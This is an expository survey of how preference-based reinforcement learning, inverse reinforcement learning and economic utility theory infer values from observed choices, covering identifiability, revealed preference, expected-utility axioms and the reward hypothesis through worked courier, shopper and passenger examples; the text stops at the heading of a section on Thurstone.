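# Preference-based reinforcement learning, inverse reinforcement learning and utility theory

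## Choices, utilities and rewards: the basic terms

Preference-based reinforcement learning, inverse reinforcement learning and utility theory all try to work out someone's values from their observed choices. Utility theory is the oldest of the three and belongs mainly to economics, psychology and philosophy. The other two are branches of machine learning, developed because it is often hard to specify what a machine should aim for.

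Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In chess the reward is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) contrasts chess with tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which nobody has a ready reward formula. People can still do these tasks and tell a good attempt from a bad one. Inverse reinforcement learning learns from their demonstrations, while preference-based reinforcement learning learns from their judgments of which attempts are better.

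A *utility* is a number that represents how much a chooser prefers an outcome, with larger numbers for more preferred outcomes. Suppose someone has a utility of 2 for option A, 1 for option B and 0 for option C. She picks A when all three are available, and B when only B and C are. These numbers describe her well if we can predict her choices from them, whether or not she has them in her head.

### Choices that follow one another

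Picking from A, B and C is over in one move. Driving, cooking and conversation are not, and for these the standard model is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities with which an action leads to each possible next state, a reward function and a discount factor. The *reward function* r(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way,

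r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Definitions differ a little on γ. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep it strictly below 1, because they study tasks that may go on for ever. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, allow γ = 1, which means no discounting and does no harm when a task ends after a few steps.

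A courier with a very short working day makes a convenient example. There is no discounting.

| State | Action | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | y | 1 | the trip ends |
| s | x | 0 | the courier reaches state u |
| u | the only action | 2 | the trip ends |

Taking y gives a return of 1. Taking x gives rewards of 0 and then 2, for a return of 2. A courier who maximises return therefore takes x, although y gives a higher reward at the first step.

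A *trajectory* is a full sequence of states and actions, such as the trip from s through u to the end. A *segment*, which Skalse and colleagues call a "fragment", is part of a trajectory, such as the single step from s to u. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always take x in s" is an optimal policy, and "take x in s nine times in ten" is a policy with an expected return of 1.9.

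The return connects this framework to utility. If each trip is an outcome and its return is its utility, the trip through u has utility 2 and the short trip has utility 1. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explicitly assumes that the utility of a trajectory equals the sum of the rewards of its steps. This assumption may not hold for a passenger who judges a journey by its worst moment.

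Evidence about the reward function comes in two main forms. A *demonstration* is observed behaviour, such as a log of the courier's trips, which the observer treats as a sign of the reward the agent pursues. A *comparison* is a judgement that one of two items is better. The items may be two segments of a robot's movement or two answers from a chatbot. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a collection of human judgements on language models' answers. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such facts can change. The person preferred the second answer. Some schemes, such as the one in *TREND* (2025), also let the judge declare a tie.

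With these terms the two machine-learning problems are short to state.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes demonstrations and an MDP without a reward function, and returns a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal or close to it.

*Preference-based reinforcement learning* fits a reward function to comparisons between pieces of behaviour, and usually also trains a policy to score well on that function.

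The second description fits most of the field, but not all of it. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes methods that estimate a utility function from methods that learn a policy directly from comparisons. The terminology has also changed. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) treat "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as a broader term than "preference-based reinforcement learning", covering comparisons, corrections, advice and comments in ordinary language. They concede that many researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

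A demonstration requires someone who can do the task well, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. A comparison requires only a judge, who may be unable to do the task. But it provides very little information, since a single label may cover several seconds of movement or a page of text.

Most of this would be familiar to an economist. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes learning from comparisons as estimating an ordinary choice model whose alternatives are trajectory segments. On learning from demonstrations, Rawat and Rust claim that econometricians who infer preferences from a series of decisions and computer scientists who infer rewards from an expert's behaviour use the same MDP framework.

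### Existence, uniqueness and link

Three questions come up whenever anyone tries to read values off choices, whatever the field.

**Does any utility fit the choices?** This is the question of existence. For the chooser with utilities 2, 1 and 0, the answer is yes. But a utility for someone who picks A over B, B over C, and C over A would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which no numbers satisfy. If the pattern is stable, this person has no utility to recover, and any utility an algorithm returns will fail to fit at least one of the choices.

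**Uniqueness** is the question of which other utilities fit the same information equally well. If we know only which option the chooser takes from each menu, utilities of 100, 1 and 0 for options A, B and C fit as well as 2, 1 and 0. Such information is *ordinal*, meaning that it gives only the ranking. *Cardinal* information also gives the relative sizes of the differences, for instance that the step from C to B is as large as the step from B to A. A *positive affine transformation*, which multiplies every utility by the same positive constant and then adds the same constant to each, preserves cardinal information. Multiplying 2, 1 and 0 by 3 and adding 5 gives 11, 8 and 5, which are still equally spaced. Squaring 2, 1 and 0 gives 4, 1 and 0, which keeps the ranking but not the equal spacing.

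For single choices from a menu, the ranking is all one needs. But a ranking of single steps does not determine the ranking of whole trips, because returns are sums of rewards. If the courier's reward for x drops from 0 to −3, the three rewards keep their order, but the trip through u now brings −1, and the best action in s is y.

Adding a constant also needs more care here than with A, B and C. Adding it once to each outcome is harmless, but adding it to the reward at every step can change behaviour when the trips differ in length. For example, subtracting 2 from every reward in the original table lowers the short trip's total from 1 to −1 and the total for the two-step trip through u from 2 to −2, so the courier's best choice switches to the short trip.

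This is a question of *identification*, that is, whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the utility and, if so, up to which transformations. Skalse and colleagues formalize it. Let R be the true reward function and f(R) the unlimited data it would generate, for example the complete ranking of trajectories by return. From these data, a learner can at best find some R′ with f(R′) = f(R). Let g(R) be what the learner uses the reward to compute, for example an optimal policy. The data are sufficient for computing g(R) if every R′ with f(R′) = f(R) also has g(R′) = g(R).

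Ambiguity is therefore not always a defect. An observer who sees only that the courier always takes x cannot tell whether the delivery at u is worth 2, 1.5 or 200, and for planning the same trip tomorrow it makes no difference. But the ambiguity can be very wide. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) note the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

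A *link function* turns the difference between two options' utilities into the probability of choosing one over the other. Suppose a person chooses B over A one time in ten. If people always take the option with the highest utility, no single utility function fits her choices. If the probability of a choice instead depends on the difference in utility, a utility function may well fit, and how often she chooses B is evidence of how far apart the utilities of A and B are. The usual link function is logit choice, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility.

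The link matters even more in the courier's case. When an observer sees the courier take y, several explanations are possible. The courier may value y more than both steps of the longer trip together, he may prefer the longer trip and have taken y by mistake, or he may never look past the first reward. These explanations imply different reward functions but fit the same action. The observer can separate them only by assuming something about how the courier chooses, and that one observation can't test the assumption.

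### Why copying the behaviour is not enough

A machine meant to behave like an expert could simply copy the expert, without using a reward function. In *behaviour cloning*, computer scientists train a policy to reproduce the action the expert took in each recorded state.

Sometimes knowing the rewards is the goal in itself, as in preference elicitation, which Ramachandran and Amir (2007) mention. The main argument for learning rewards, though, is that they help predict behaviour in new situations. Suppose that the road from s to u sometimes floods, and that with probability q the courier who takes x gets stuck and finishes with nothing. The expected return of x is then 2(1 − q), against 1 for y. The reward function therefore predicts that a courier who maximises return will switch to y once q exceeds one half. A policy copied in dry weather has no such threshold and takes x regardless of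 q.

Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that slight changes in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function carries over. Economists use the same reasoning to forecast the effects of policies that no government has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data hardly show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and then computed what the same consumers would do under other taxes. In the model, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut emissions. These predictions are only as good as the estimated preferences. Google Maps has deployed a route preference function with 360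 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, which improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

Copying an expert has trouble even when the environment stays the same. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a cloned policy makes a small error, which takes the robot to a state the expert rarely visited, where the policy has little training data and makes a larger error. An algorithm named DAgger addresses this without a reward function. The robot acts, the expert labels the states it reached with the actions he would have taken, and the robot trains again on the enlarged data. DAgger works well on many tasks, but it takes a lot of the expert's time.

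A weakness of recovering values is that the observer gets a reward function that fits the courier's behaviour but may not be the true one. For example, the observer could assign a reward of 2 to x and 0 to the action at u, leaving y at 1. This changes neither the return of each trip nor the best policy in dry weather. It is an instance of potential shaping, a family of changes to the reward that leave optimal policies unchanged. But the courier now receives the 2 before the flood can do any harm, so this reward function, like the copied policy, wrongly predicts that the courier will take x even when the road is certain to flood.

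Experiments in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) support this. Several methods each received 100 expert trajectories in small random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. They were scored by their worst shortfall from the best achievable value over 1,000 environments with the same reward and new transition probabilities. When the ten training environments differed from one another to a similar degree, the shortfall (times 100) was 15.05 for a policy cloned in one environment and a slightly worse 18.18 for a reward function learned in one. Learning a reward function by cycling through all ten reduced it to 3.15.

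Variety in the demonstrations accounted for much of that improvement, since a method that imitates experts across varied environments, also without a reward function, scored 4.91 (lower is better). When the training environments differed more irregularly, that method scored 24.47, and cycling through the ten environments gave 19.59, barely better than the 20.01 of plain cloning. The best result in this setting, 12.63, came from a reward learner that chose which environments to see the expert in. The experts in these tests also behaved exactly as the learning method assumed, which real experts will not.

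Theoretical results support this. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about the demonstrator, a reward function inferred from behaviour in one environment is not guaranteed to lead to the right policy in another, even when the two environments are nearly alike. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) found extra conditions under which one expert is enough for small changes in the environment. They also showed that two experts with the same reward can suffice for any change if their environments differ enough. The courier example shows why a second environment helps. On days when the road floods with probability 0.6, he takes y if he values the delivery at u, because x is then worth only 0.8 to him,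 but he sets off for u as usual if he values x itself.

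## Axioms for utility, from consumer choice in 1938 to reward functions in 2022

Observing an agent in a second environment can rule out reward functions that fit its behavior in the first. Price changes help economists in the same way. They change which baskets a shopper can afford, so each purchase gives new evidence about her tastes.

### Which purchases fit a utility

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to build the theory of demand on purchases alone, since nobody could observe utility directly. If a shopper buys basket x when she could have afforded basket y, she reveals that she prefers x to y. Under Samuelson's *weak axiom of revealed preference*, she must not buy y on another occasion when she could have afforded x. *Remarks on the Afriat's theorem and the Monge-Kantorovich problem* (Kolesnikov, 2013) describes how Houthakker extended the axiom from pairs of baskets to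 longer chains, and how Afriat worked out when a finite list of purchases fits some utility function.

Take a shopper who buys only bread and cheese.

| Week | Bread costs | Cheese costs | She buys | She spends | The other week's basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1 | €2 | 2 bread, 4 cheese | €10 | €8 |
| 2 | €2 | €1 | 4 bread, 2 cheese | €10 | €8 |

In week 1 she could have bought the basket with more bread and had €2 left over. If she always prefers more food, the basket with more cheese must have the higher utility. By the same reasoning, her week 2 purchase implies that the basket with more bread has the higher utility, so no utility function fits both purchases.

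The assumption that the shopper likes having more is essential. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that without it, any list of purchases fits a constant utility, which makes her indifferent between all baskets. Similarly, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior.

Afriat's theorem (1967) turns on a condition that economists now call the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*. Follow any chain of purchases in which the shopper could each time have afforded the next basket in the chain. The last basket must not be one that she bought when the first was strictly cheaper. Afriat proved that purchases satisfy this condition exactly when some increasing utility fits them. The proof also builds one. Write p·x for the cost of basket x at prices p. If the condition holds, there are numbers u₁, u₂, … and positive numbers λ₁,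 λ₂, … such that for every pair of weeks s and t

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

and the utility

U(x) = the smallest, over all weeks t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)

fits every purchase. The number λₜ acts as the value of an extra euro in week t.

Swapping the two baskets in the table gives an example where the construction works. The shopper now spends €8 each week, and the other basket would have cost €10, which is over her budget. With u₁ = u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the utility of b loaves and c cheeses is the smaller of b + 2c − 8 and 2b + c − 8. In week 1 her budget keeps b + 2c at or below 8, so no affordable basket has a utility above 0, and the basket she bought has a utility of exactly 0. But u₁ = 1 also satisfies the inequalities, and it ranks the week 1 basket above the week 2 basket. The two weeks of data therefore don't determine even how she ranks these two baskets.

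More purchases would narrow the ranking of baskets, but they could never determine the differences in utility between them. A consumer who maximises U makes the same purchases as one who maximises U³ or any other increasing function of U, so the utility is only ordinal. A finite list of purchases also cannot reveal the shape of the utility function. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) notes that assuming a concave utility, in which further units never add more than earlier ones did, has no testable consequences beyond those of a much looser assumption.

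*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) uses Afriat's theorem for inverse reinforcement learning, to test whether an enemy radar adapts its behaviour to maximise a utility. A drone's manoeuvres take the place of prices, and the radar's responses take the place of purchases. Because the utility is ordinal, Krishnamurthy considers a single best estimate useless and instead computes the set of utilities that fit the observations. If the set is empty, the radar does not maximise any utility of the assumed kind.

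This test is often too strict for real shoppers. In 1973 Afriat proposed a way to measure how serious a violation is. His method treats a purchase as evidence of preference only over baskets that would have cost less than some fraction of what the shopper spent. In the table above, the contradiction disappears once that fraction falls to 0.8, so the purchases fit a shopper who wastes up to a fifth of her budget.

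### Measuring utility with gambles

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to predict choices under risk. For example, two people might both prefer A to B and B to C, but the first has utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the second has 2, 1.9 and 0. They choose alike from every menu of A, B and C. An even gamble on A and C has an expected utility of 1 for both, so the first person is indifferent between the gamble and B, while the second prefers B.

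John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used such choices to give utility a scale in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The gamble pL + (1 − p)M gives L with probability p and M otherwise, where L and M may be outcomes or further gambles. L ≽ M means that the chooser finds L at least as good as M. The modern form of their theorem uses four axioms.

- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
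- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p at which the chooser is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
- Independence: L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for any N and any p above 0.

Independence is the least obvious of the axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, justify it with a coin that someone has already tossed but not yet shown. If it landed heads, you get N whatever you choose. If it landed tails, you get your choice of L or M. Your choice matters only if the coin landed tails, so you should choose as if it did.

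The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they rank gambles by the expected value of some utility function u. The proof also shows how to measure u. The best outcome A gets a utility of 1 and the worst outcome C gets 0. The utility of B is the probability p at which the chooser is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. For the two people above, p is 0.5 and 0.95.

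Uniqueness follows from the same indifference. Suppose u and v both rank this person's gambles by expected value. If she is indifferent between x and pA + (1 − p)C, then

u(x) = p u(A) + (1 − p) u(C)
v(x) = p v(A) + (1 − p) v(C)

with the same p in both lines, because p is a fact about her choices. Solving the first line for p and putting it into the second gives v(x) = a + b u(x), where b = (v(A) − v(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)) is positive and a is a constant. Any two such utilities therefore differ only by a positive affine transformation. Squaring the first person's utilities is not such a transformation. It gives the even gamble an expected utility of 2 and B only 1, so it wrongly predicts that she will take the gamble.

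Gambles thus turn ordinal information into cardinal information, but the resulting numbers may not measure how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. A person may refuse to swap B for a 90% chance of A because she finds B almost as good as A, or because she dislikes taking chances. Either way, B has a utility above 0.9 on the scale from 0 to 1.

### When nobody states the odds

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's chooser knows the probabilities. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has to supply her own. The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with such choices in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He considered preferences between *acts*, each of which has a consequence in every possible state of the world, and gave axioms under which the chooser behaves as if she maximised

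Σ P(s) u(f(s)),

where f(s) is the consequence of act f in state s. The axioms determine the probabilities P uniquely and the utility u up to a positive affine transformation. An observer can therefore work out both beliefs and values from choices alone.

We can infer a person's beliefs from the bets she chooses. If she prefers a bet that pays €10 if it rains tomorrow to one that pays €10 if it stays dry, she thinks rain is more likely. We can put a number on that belief by finding an event, made from a long series of coin tosses, that she is equally willing to bet on. Savage's version of independence is the *sure-thing principle*. If two acts have the same consequences whenever some event occurs, her preference between them should depend only on their consequences when it does not occur.

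This recovery of beliefs works only if €10 is worth as much to her in the rain as on a dry day. Suppose she does not care which of the two bets she gets. Using Savage's method, we would infer that she thinks rain and dry weather equally likely. But she might think rain twice as likely, with probability 2/3, and have twice as much use for money on dry days. The two bets are then worth 2/3 × 1 and 1/3 × 2, which are equal. In general, the predicted choices stay the same if one multiplies the probability of a state by any positive factor, divides the utilities in that state by the same factor, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

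Robert Aumann raised this objection in a letter to Savage in 1971. His example was a man who must decide how to bet while the wife he loves faces a dangerous operation. Money will mean little to him if she dies, so his bets are a poor guide to how likely he thinks she is to survive. Savage admitted the difficulty but defended describing consequences so that their value does not depend on the state, even where this sounds strange. This defence preserves the theorem, but an observer still cannot tell from the choices whether a description of the consequences is correct.

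The courier's choice of the short trip y poses the same problem. He may expect a flood on the way to u, or he may care little about the delivery there. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by assuming that the demonstrator knows the true transition probabilities. If he doesn't, his mistaken beliefs cause errors in the estimated reward.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published pairs of gambles for which many people's choices violate independence. One common version uses a lottery with 100 tickets. People choose first between gambles 1 and 2, then between gambles 3 and 4.

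| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose gamble 1 over 2, for the certain million, and gamble 4 over 3. If u(0), u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of the prizes, the first choice requires 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0), and the second requires the reverse. The two requirements conflict because, as the table shows, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both gambles in a pair, and the remaining columns are identical in the two pairs.

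Savage made the usual choices when he first saw the problem. After laying it out in this way, he decided he had made a mistake and changed his second choice. He thought the axioms should correct our preferences, so he did not count a violation as evidence against them. Allais thought the usual choices were reasonable because he saw certainty as valuable in itself. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave participants written arguments for both positions, and most of those who had violated the axiom kept their choices. This result counts against the view that violations are slips people would correct on reflection.

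Another defence is to describe the outcomes differently. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million brings regret, so "nothing" is a worse outcome in gamble 2 than in gamble 4, and the choices do not contradict each other. But if we may split outcomes whenever a choice looks inconsistent, independence no longer rules anything out. Each split therefore needs a justification beyond removing the inconsistency, and regret may well provide one.

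In machine learning, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, answer that expressing a goal is different from how people behave in pursuing it. People may choose badly and still have goals that satisfy the axioms. This is a fair answer for a designer who wants to write down a goal for a machine, but it is less useful to an observer, who has only the behaviour. If people are especially drawn to certainty, comparing B for certain with gambles on A and C will overstate the utility of B, while questions in which every option is risky will give a different number. Daniel Kahneman and Tversky developed *prospect theory* (1979) partly to describe this effect. It replaces the probabilities with decision weights, so an observer who adopts it has to estimate the weights as well as the utilities.

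### From outcomes to histories

An outcome in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can be a whole trajectory. Their axioms then give each trajectory a utility but do not restrict how the utilities of different trajectories relate, so a trajectory's utility need not be a sum of rewards.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans studied the relation between periods in 1960, for endless sequences of consumption x₁, x₂, x₃, … without any gambles. His main assumption was *stationarity*. If two sequences begin with the same consumption, removing that first period and moving everything else one period forward leaves the preference between them unchanged. With some further conditions, he showed that utility takes a recursive form,

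U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …)),

where V increases in both of its arguments. The utility of the future enters as a single number. Koopmans obtained the familiar discounted sum only by also assuming that the trade-off between the first two periods does not depend on what comes later.

People do not always have stationary preferences. Bowling and colleagues mention someone who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 when day 100 arrives. If he cares about the length of the wait and not the date, his preferences are not stationary.

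Reinforcement learning needs a similar result for gambles over histories. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling and colleagues asked which preferences make it true. A history in their framework is a finite sequence of transitions, each consisting of an observation and an action. Write t·A for history A with transition t placed in front of it. They add one axiom to the four of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Its idea is that placing t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

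u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

An axiom about preferences may not mention u, so they moved the negative terms across and divided by 1 + γ(t). Each side then becomes the expected utility of a gamble, and the axiom, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*, requires indifference between the two gambles:

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A.

The axiom is easiest to picture when γ(t) = 1. A fair coin decides whether you get history A or history B, and one of the two will be delayed by the step t. The axiom requires you to be indifferent to which one is delayed, even if A is far better than B.

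The theorem follows in a few lines. Let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to 0. Call the utility of the single transition t its reward, r(t). The equation above becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every history h. Applying it again to the rest of h, one step at a time, gives a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues also proved the converse, that every utility of this form satisfies the five axioms. The discount factor may vary from step to step, and it comes out of the preferences. The designer is not free to choose it for convenience.

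The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant. We can no longer add a constant, because the empty history has a utility of 0. An observer of the courier could not determine the reward nearly this precisely, since, as we saw, moving the reward of 2 from the delivery at u to the action x leaves the return of every complete trip unchanged. But the theorem also relies on preferences about trips that break off. A trip that stops on reaching u is worth 0 in the original table, less than the short trip, but 2 after the change, which is more. Someone who could ask the courier about unfinished trips could therefore tell the two reward functions apart, provided the courier has preferences about such trips.

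### Preferences that no reward function fits

Suppose a passenger rates each leg of a journey from 0 to 10 and judges the whole journey by its worst leg. If a leg rated 4 is followed by either of two continuations, rated 6 and 9, both journeys rate 4. The choice of continuation makes no difference, so the discount factor γ for the first leg must be 0. But if the continuations are rated 2 and 9, the journeys rate 2 and 4, so γ cannot be 0, and no reward function on single legs can represent his preferences.

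A richer state solves the problem. If the state records the worst leg so far, the reward for each new leg can be the change it makes to that record, and these rewards sum to the right total. Bowling and colleagues observe that the same method works for any utility over histories, as long as the reward may depend on the whole history h. The reward of a step t is then the change in utility it brings, u(h·t) − u(h). With unlimited memory, the four original axioms are therefore enough for the reward hypothesis. The hypothesis becomes a serious restriction when the reward must depend on the latest transition alone.

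Other goals fail because what the agent should do next depends on what it did before, which violates the new axiom. In an example by David Abel and colleagues, which Bowling and colleagues discuss, an agent should take different actions in two states, but it does not matter which action it takes in which state. The right action in one state therefore depends on what the agent did in the other.

Goals with a constraint on an average can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants as many trips as possible, provided that its expected safety margin is not negative. An aggressive plan yields 30 trips with a margin of −1, a cautious plan yields 10 trips with a margin of 0, and a day in the depot yields no trips and a margin of 1. The company prefers the cautious plan because the aggressive one breaks the constraint. But if a coin flip decides between each plan and a day in the depot, the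 aggressive plan averages 15 trips with a margin of 0, while the cautious plan averages 5 trips with a margin of 0.5, so the company prefers the gamble with the aggressive plan.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a related result shortly before Bowling and colleagues, starting from *memorylessness*. This axiom requires that a common past never change the preference between two possible futures. It yields u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) u(h), where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number, including one above 1. Suppose step a is worth 1 and leaves the value of later steps unchanged, while step b is worth 0 but doubles the value of everything after it. Alone, a is better, but if a step worth 2 follows, a gives 1 + 2 = 3 and b gives 0 + 2 × 2 = 4. Ordinary rewards without discounting cannot represent this reversal. To rule it out, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, *additivity*,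 which makes every multiplier equal to 1. They can still treat ordinary discounting as a small chance that the process ends after each step.

They add a third, still stronger axiom for goals where only the result counts, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not gymnastics or diving. The utility of a trajectory is then φ(s′) − φ(s), the potential of its final state minus that of its first. Potential shaping also uses such differences, so without discounting it adds the same amount to every trajectory with the same start and end.

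In *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets*, Megiddo (2023) argues that utility cannot be additive across bets. Someone may prefer a certain $400 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. If the utilities of separate bets add up, she should take the $400 every time, however often she gets the offer. But over 100 rounds, gambling every time brings $50,000 on average and beats the certain $40,000 about 97% of the time. According to Megiddo, she must prefer to gamble if there are enough rounds, which contradicts additivity.

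The last step does not follow. Samuelson showed in 1963 that someone who would refuse a bet at every level of wealth should also refuse a long series of such bets. If her utility is 1 − e^(−x/1000), where x is her total in dollars, the gamble is worth the same to her as about $380 for certain, however much she already has, so she declines it in all 100 rounds. This utility also has the form in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, because receiving z dollars gives a reward of 1 − e^(−z/1000) and multiplies the value of everything later by e^(−z/1000).

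Megiddo is right that bets interact for many other utilities. His example has two rounds and u(x) = ln(1 + x). A person who has already won $1,000 should gamble in the second round, because the gamble adds an expected 0.346 to her utility and the $400 adds only 0.336. If she has only $400 from the first round, she should take the second $400. Her preference about the future depends on her past winnings, so memorylessness fails if the state omits them. Once the state includes her wealth, the reward for each round can be the increase in u, which is Megiddo's "conditional utility", and these rewards add up correctly. His argument therefore counts against adding up utilities measured one bet at a time, but not against summing rewards over a suitable state.

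### Rewards with more than one number

Continuity requires you to accept some risk of any outcome, however bad, in return for an improvement. If you prefer a good day to an ordinary day and an ordinary day to a fatal accident, there must be some chance of the accident that you would accept to have a good day instead of an ordinary one. Some people want to design machines that accept no such trade. Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences which satisfy the other three axioms still have a utility, but one made up of several numbers in order of priority. In this *lexicographic* ranking, the second numbers matter only if the first are equal, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letters only if the first letters match.

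*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this to sequences. Its *Safety First* axiom introduces an unsafe outcome so bad that any gamble with a positive chance of it is worse than every safe gamble. Two numbers are then enough to represent utility, with (0, u) for a safe outcome and (−1, 0) for the unsafe one. One policy beats another if it is more likely to stay safe, or if it is equally safe and has higher expected utility.

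An ordinary reward function can only approximate this with a large penalty. If two safe outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0 and the unsafe outcome has a utility of −1,000, an agent maximising expected utility will still accept any risk of the unsafe outcome below 1 in 1,001 to get the better safe outcome. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it.

Assuming memorylessness, Shakerinava and colleagues again get a recursive formula, in which the rewards are vectors and matrices replace discount factors. Under a condition that corresponds to discounting, there is always a policy that is optimal from every starting state and does not choose at random. Goals with constraints, like the taxi company's, are also often meant to keep a machine safe, but they guarantee neither property.

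A serious drawback of these preferences is that the smallest gain in safety outweighs any amount of everything else. A taxi that gave avoiding crashes this kind of priority would stay in the garage if every trip carried some risk of a crash. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that situations where objectives allow no trade-off may be uncommon.

### What a learner assumes by fitting a reward function

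Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the expert maximises an unknown reward. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some tasks correspond to no reward function, and that they, like the field in general, get around this by assuming that the expert optimises one. Under the axioms, this assumption requires the expert to have complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence and continuity, and to value the future the same way regardless of any history not contained in the recorded state. Most algorithms also assume a single, known discount factor.

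Observations in one environment will rarely expose a false assumption. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a reward of 1 for the action a given policy takes in each state, and −1 for any other action, makes that policy optimal. So every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state fits some reward function, even if the person following it has no consistent goals. A shopper's choices could fail Afriat's test because the shopper was assumed to have the same utility function under several budgets. A comparable test here would require observations from several environments with the same reward function.

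Suppose the courier on the flooding road strictly prefers x to y when the road is sure to be dry, y to x when it floods with probability 0.3, and x to y again when it floods with probability 0.4. The expected return of x is r(x) + (1 − q)v, where q is the chance of a flood and v is the value of the delivery at u. This is a straight line in q, while the return of y is constant, so x cannot have the higher return at q = 0, the lower at 0.3 and the higher again at 0.4. If the courier knows the odds, no reward function fits his three preferences.

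Preference-based reinforcement learning can fail more visibly, because no reward function fits a judge's comparisons if they form a cycle. But comparisons between segments that have already happened involve no gambles, so they do not test independence, and a reward can fit them and still be the wrong utility. Our passenger, who rates a journey by its worst leg, might compare many journeys of two legs each. A reward of −3^(10−k) for a leg rated k agrees with every strict preference he expresses, because one bad leg outweighs two that are even slightly better. Suppose he is then offered a choice between a journey with two legs rated 5 and a coin toss between a journey with two legs rated 2 and one with two legs rated 9. If he ranks gambles by their expected rating, he takes the coin toss, which has an expected rating of 5.5, over the certain journey, which is rated 5. The fitted reward gives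 the coin toss an expected return of −6,564 and the certain journey −486, so a machine trained on it would choose the certain journey for him.

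## Utility from noisy choices, 1927 to 1974

Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed gambles to measure how far apart two utilities are. Psychologists found a way to measure this from ordinary choices, provided people are inconsistent, because how often someone picks A over B is evidence of the distance between the two utilities.

### Thurstone's fluctuating judgments

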